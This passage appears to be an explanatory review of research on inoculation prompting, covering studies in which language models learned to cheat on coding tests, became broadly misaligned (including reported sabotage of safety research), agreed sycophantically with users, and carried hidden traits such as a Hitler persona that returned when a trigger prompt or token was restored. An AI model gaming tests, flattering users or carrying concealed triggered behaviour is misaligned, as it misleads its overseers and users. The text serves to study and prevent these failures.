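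Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four other problems. The one most like the wordless maze experiments used restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a high score and other reviews always had a low one, so a model could predict the scores from that feature alone. In the test, the researchers reversed the connection. Models trained under a prompt that described the connection avoided most of the loss in accuracy that it would otherwise have caused. Prompts that named an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

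In another experiment, the training solutions to programming tasks all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four prompts that asked for such solutions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It presumably learned to write and format code from the examples without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, again did much worse.

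The third problem was that a model tended to agree with a user's wrong answers in mathematics. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but the effect was far weaker when "Respond" replaced "Behave". The fourth problem was toxicity in replies to online posts, and four of five prompts reduced it. Trainers also have to know what the unwanted behaviour is before they can describe it.

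### A formula for what carries over

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of the method. Let b be how often a model shows some trait before training, without the prompt, and p how often it shows the trait with the prompt. Let t be how often the training examples show it. Training under the prompt moves the model from p to t in that context, and a share k of this change carries over to situations without the prompt. Then

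trait after training, without the prompt = b + k × (t − p).

If the prompt alone makes the model show the trait as often as the examples do, t − p is zero and the model has nothing left to learn. A meaningless prompt leaves p equal to b, so most of the trait can carry over.

Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait 5% of the time before training and a wanted one 20% of the time. The unwanted trait appears in all the training examples, and the wanted one appears in 90% of them. An effective prompt raises the model's rate of the unwanted trait to 100% and doesn't affect the wanted one.

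| Training prompt | Share that carries over (k) | Unwanted trait afterwards | Wanted trait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| Meaningless | 0.8 | 81% | 76% |
| Asks for the unwanted trait | 0.8 | 5% | 76% |
| Meaningless | 0.3 | 34% | 41% |
| Asks for the unwanted trait | 0.3 | 5% | 41% |

The last two rows show two ways to suppress a trait. A good prompt removes the training pressure to learn it. A low k ties everything the model learns to the training prompt, including what the trainers wanted to keep.

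The formula also predicts that the method will fail when the prompt brings out the wanted trait too. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt to be brief. The model learned almost no brevity, but almost as much playfulness as it did without the prompt. When they used empathetic and playful answers with a prompt to be playful, the model learned little empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Over 32 measurements of this kind, k was close to 1.

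In the larger experiments, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The untrained Qwen model was a clear exception. None of the prompts made it cheat on the programming tasks, so p was no higher than b, yet some of them were very effective at preventing cheating after training. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions, but it may have begun to do so during training. The formula does not account for this change because it uses only the value of p at the start.

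### Cheating in production training

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the problem at Anthropic under conditions close to those used to train Claude. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and this led them to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions sabotage of safety research and expressions of a desire for world domination. According to Dubiński and colleagues, prompts that permitted the cheating reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude.

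Most of the results above come from answers to questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested models working as agents, which gives stronger evidence about goals. When they used ordinary safety training on conversations instead of inoculation, misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests.

The method works less well in some settings than in others. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that in reinforcement learning it only partly protects against the cheating itself (reported in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes, 2026).

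Anthropic explains the spread of misconduct in terms of characters. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. An example of cheating is therefore evidence about the assistant's character, and a character who cheats may be malicious in other ways. If the prompt asked for the cheating, the example no longer implies that the assistant may be malicious. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

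The comparison makes the idea clear, but it assumes that training selects between characters a model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen in a model built for the purpose. They taught a small model to answer as either of two characters. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A made the model answer almost always as the first character. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the ones labelled B, which the first character refused.

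Their mathematical analysis also applies to ambiguous training. Let w be the probability that the model acts as a particular character, r that character's average reward, and R the average reward over all characters. Each character has an adjustable score that determines w, and training raises the score at the rate

w × (r − R).

If two characters earn the same above-average reward, the more probable one gains probability faster, so its lead grows. A small initial difference, perhaps from words the model has read, could therefore become large even though the rewards never favour either character. Real models don't divide neatly into fixed characters, and Anthropic is unsure how complete its explanation is.

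### Behaviour that stays with the prompt

A less favourable explanation for inoculation's success is that a model trained under one fixed prompt may simply learn to behave in the new way when that prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary prompts could keep learned traits from appearing in other contexts. In the formula, this corresponds to a low k.

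One test for a low k is whether the wanted trait is suppressed too. Riché and Warncke found that it was in several of the seven experimental setups they examined. When they varied the wording of the inoculation prompt so that the model could not rely on one fixed phrase, the wanted trait often recovered, but in most cases more of the unwanted trait returned as well. They conclude that conditioning on the prompt explains part of the method's success, and that how much it explains depends on the setup.

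Using a fixed prompt can't explain the whole effect, because the irrelevant prompts in the original experiments were just as fixed as the effective ones and worked much less well. Riché and Warncke found larger effects from irrelevant prompts, possibly because they used weaker models and one training run per condition.

They also point out that a prompt describing everything the examples show leaves the model almost nothing to learn. The unwanted trait then doesn't appear because training has had little effect of any kind, and someone who tests for that trait without checking for the wanted one would count this as a success.

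Dubiński and colleagues looked for the unwanted behaviour in contexts that resembled training. They asked the usual open questions both plainly and in a form that shared features with the training examples.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers in a similar context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, flawed code that users asked for | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 90% flawed code and 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
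| GPT-4o, flawed code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The first row weakens the original finding about teaching. The model still learned to be broadly misaligned, but the request largely confined this to contexts like those in training. GPT-4o trained on the same requested code showed much less of the effect, at 0.3%. The other two rows involve no special prompt, so remedies other than inoculation can also hide a problem from ordinary tests.

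In one experiment, inoculation strengthened the hidden behaviour. The training data included 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. With inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back. A different inoculation prompt gave much better results, so this outcome is possible but not typical.

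The models had therefore not simply learned "do this when asked", because a prompt with the opposite meaning should then have prevented the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared models' internal activity under different prompts. Suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when this activity was closer to that in the training context, and this similarity predicted the return better than comparisons of the text alone. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour.

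Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why Anthropic's results look better than theirs. One is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it produced under the prompt, so the prompt already explains most of their content. When they imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original training prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

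Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including such reasoning in the examples reduced misaligned answers under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning often repeats that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as a longer inoculation prompt. Cheating on a coding task may also suggest malice less strongly than insecure code or a Nazi persona does. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the training prompt, so their 75 to 90% reduction does not show how the models would behave in contexts that resemble that prompt.

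### Giving a new word a meaning

If ordinary words in a later prompt can resemble the training prompt, a training prompt with an invented word might work better. The word would have no earlier associations, like the made-up names in some versions of the preschoolers' card sort. But a meaningless prompt doesn't inoculate, so the model has to learn what the word means first.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that it can. They taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first round of training, the same German training made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only when the model had already learned to connect Alice with German. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capital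 letters, one name had a much weaker effect than the other.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of a new token they had added to its vocabulary. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of text about AIs, in which the new token names a special context where the AIs may misbehave for research purposes. Elsewhere, the AIs behave well. After general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations with harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, with the token in the prompts. In some versions, the answers were also in German, in capitals, in verse or in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers then tested the model without the token.

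On questions like those in the harmful examples, the misalignment rate was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model not given the documents. On more distant tests it was 0.17, compared with 0.41. The harmless styles still carried over to new subjects. The same prompts without the documents did not reduce misalignment, so a fixed marker in the prompt was not enough.

Some of the benefit did not depend on what the documents were about. O'Brien and colleagues trained other models on documents that linked the token to a harmless behaviour, such as turning every conversation to baking. On average, these documents lowered misalignment by 9 percentage points on similar questions and 13 on distant ones, compared with about 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the effect on distant questions may therefore come simply from learning that behaviour can depend on the token.

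The method was also hard to scale. It did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on distant questions but not noticeably on similar ones. The researchers had tuned their settings for the 120-billion-parameter model, so size itself may not be the cause. Adding more text did not reliably help either. Across nine models, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents. It rose again with more, reaching 0.38 on similar questions with 1.8 billion tokens. This may be because models learn the descriptions of misconduct more easily than the condition attached to them.

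Plain English prompts did better than the new token on similar questions, about as well on distant ones, and preserved the harmless styles at least as well. The new token's one advantage came when reinforcement learning rewarded only harmful advice. With the best set of documents, misalignment stayed low in every training run, whereas plain prompting failed to keep it low in at least one. When the rewards also favoured following formatting instructions, plain prompting again did better.

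The behaviour also occurred without the token. Ordinary prompts that suggested a similar setting raised the misalignment rate on similar questions from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. They had no such effect before the harmful fine-tuning.

### Hiding a trait behind a token

Africa and Holmes trained the new token differently. They adjusted only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the unwanted trait and one without. The model had to name the trait, recognise it and compare answers that had more or less of it. They then used the token as the entire prompt for the harmful examples, and mixed in clean examples without it. Before using the finished model, they removed the token from its vocabulary so that no user could enter it.

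The method worked well on several kinds of harmful advice. For extreme sports advice, a Qwen model trained under an English label gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when asked for the trait in English, while one trained under the new token did so 0.1% of the time. With the new token, Qwen and Gemma models also kept a wanted trait, adding historical background, about as well as with the English label, but an OLMo model lost part of it.

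The trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back, so it was still in the model. The token works much like an instruction whose wording only the developer has. Changing this input changes what the model does, but the ability and tendency to give reckless advice are in the fine-tuned weights. A competing method, gradient routing, tries to delete the trait by sending what the model learns from harmful examples into separate parameters that developers later remove. It generally let less of the unwanted trait through, but on extreme sports the Gemma model kept the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with the token method.

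Ordinary text could still elicit the trait when the new token had not been trained on pairs. In the sports and finance tasks, none of about 1,040 typed prompts brought the model's internal activity close to the state the trained token produced. Stronger attacks still recovered part of the trait in Gemma and OLMo, and anyone with access to a model's weights has other ways to undo its training.

The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. After training on conversations in which the assistant agreed with users, the Qwen model endorsed 27% of wrong answers if it had trained with the token, 18% with an English label and 30% without inoculation. An ordinary request to be mean still produced harassment, more so after training with the token than with the English label. Blocking users' access to the token cannot prevent a trait that appears without it. Africa and Holmes found that the more fine-tuning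 had shifted a model's normal behaviour towards a trait, the more often the trait appeared with no label.
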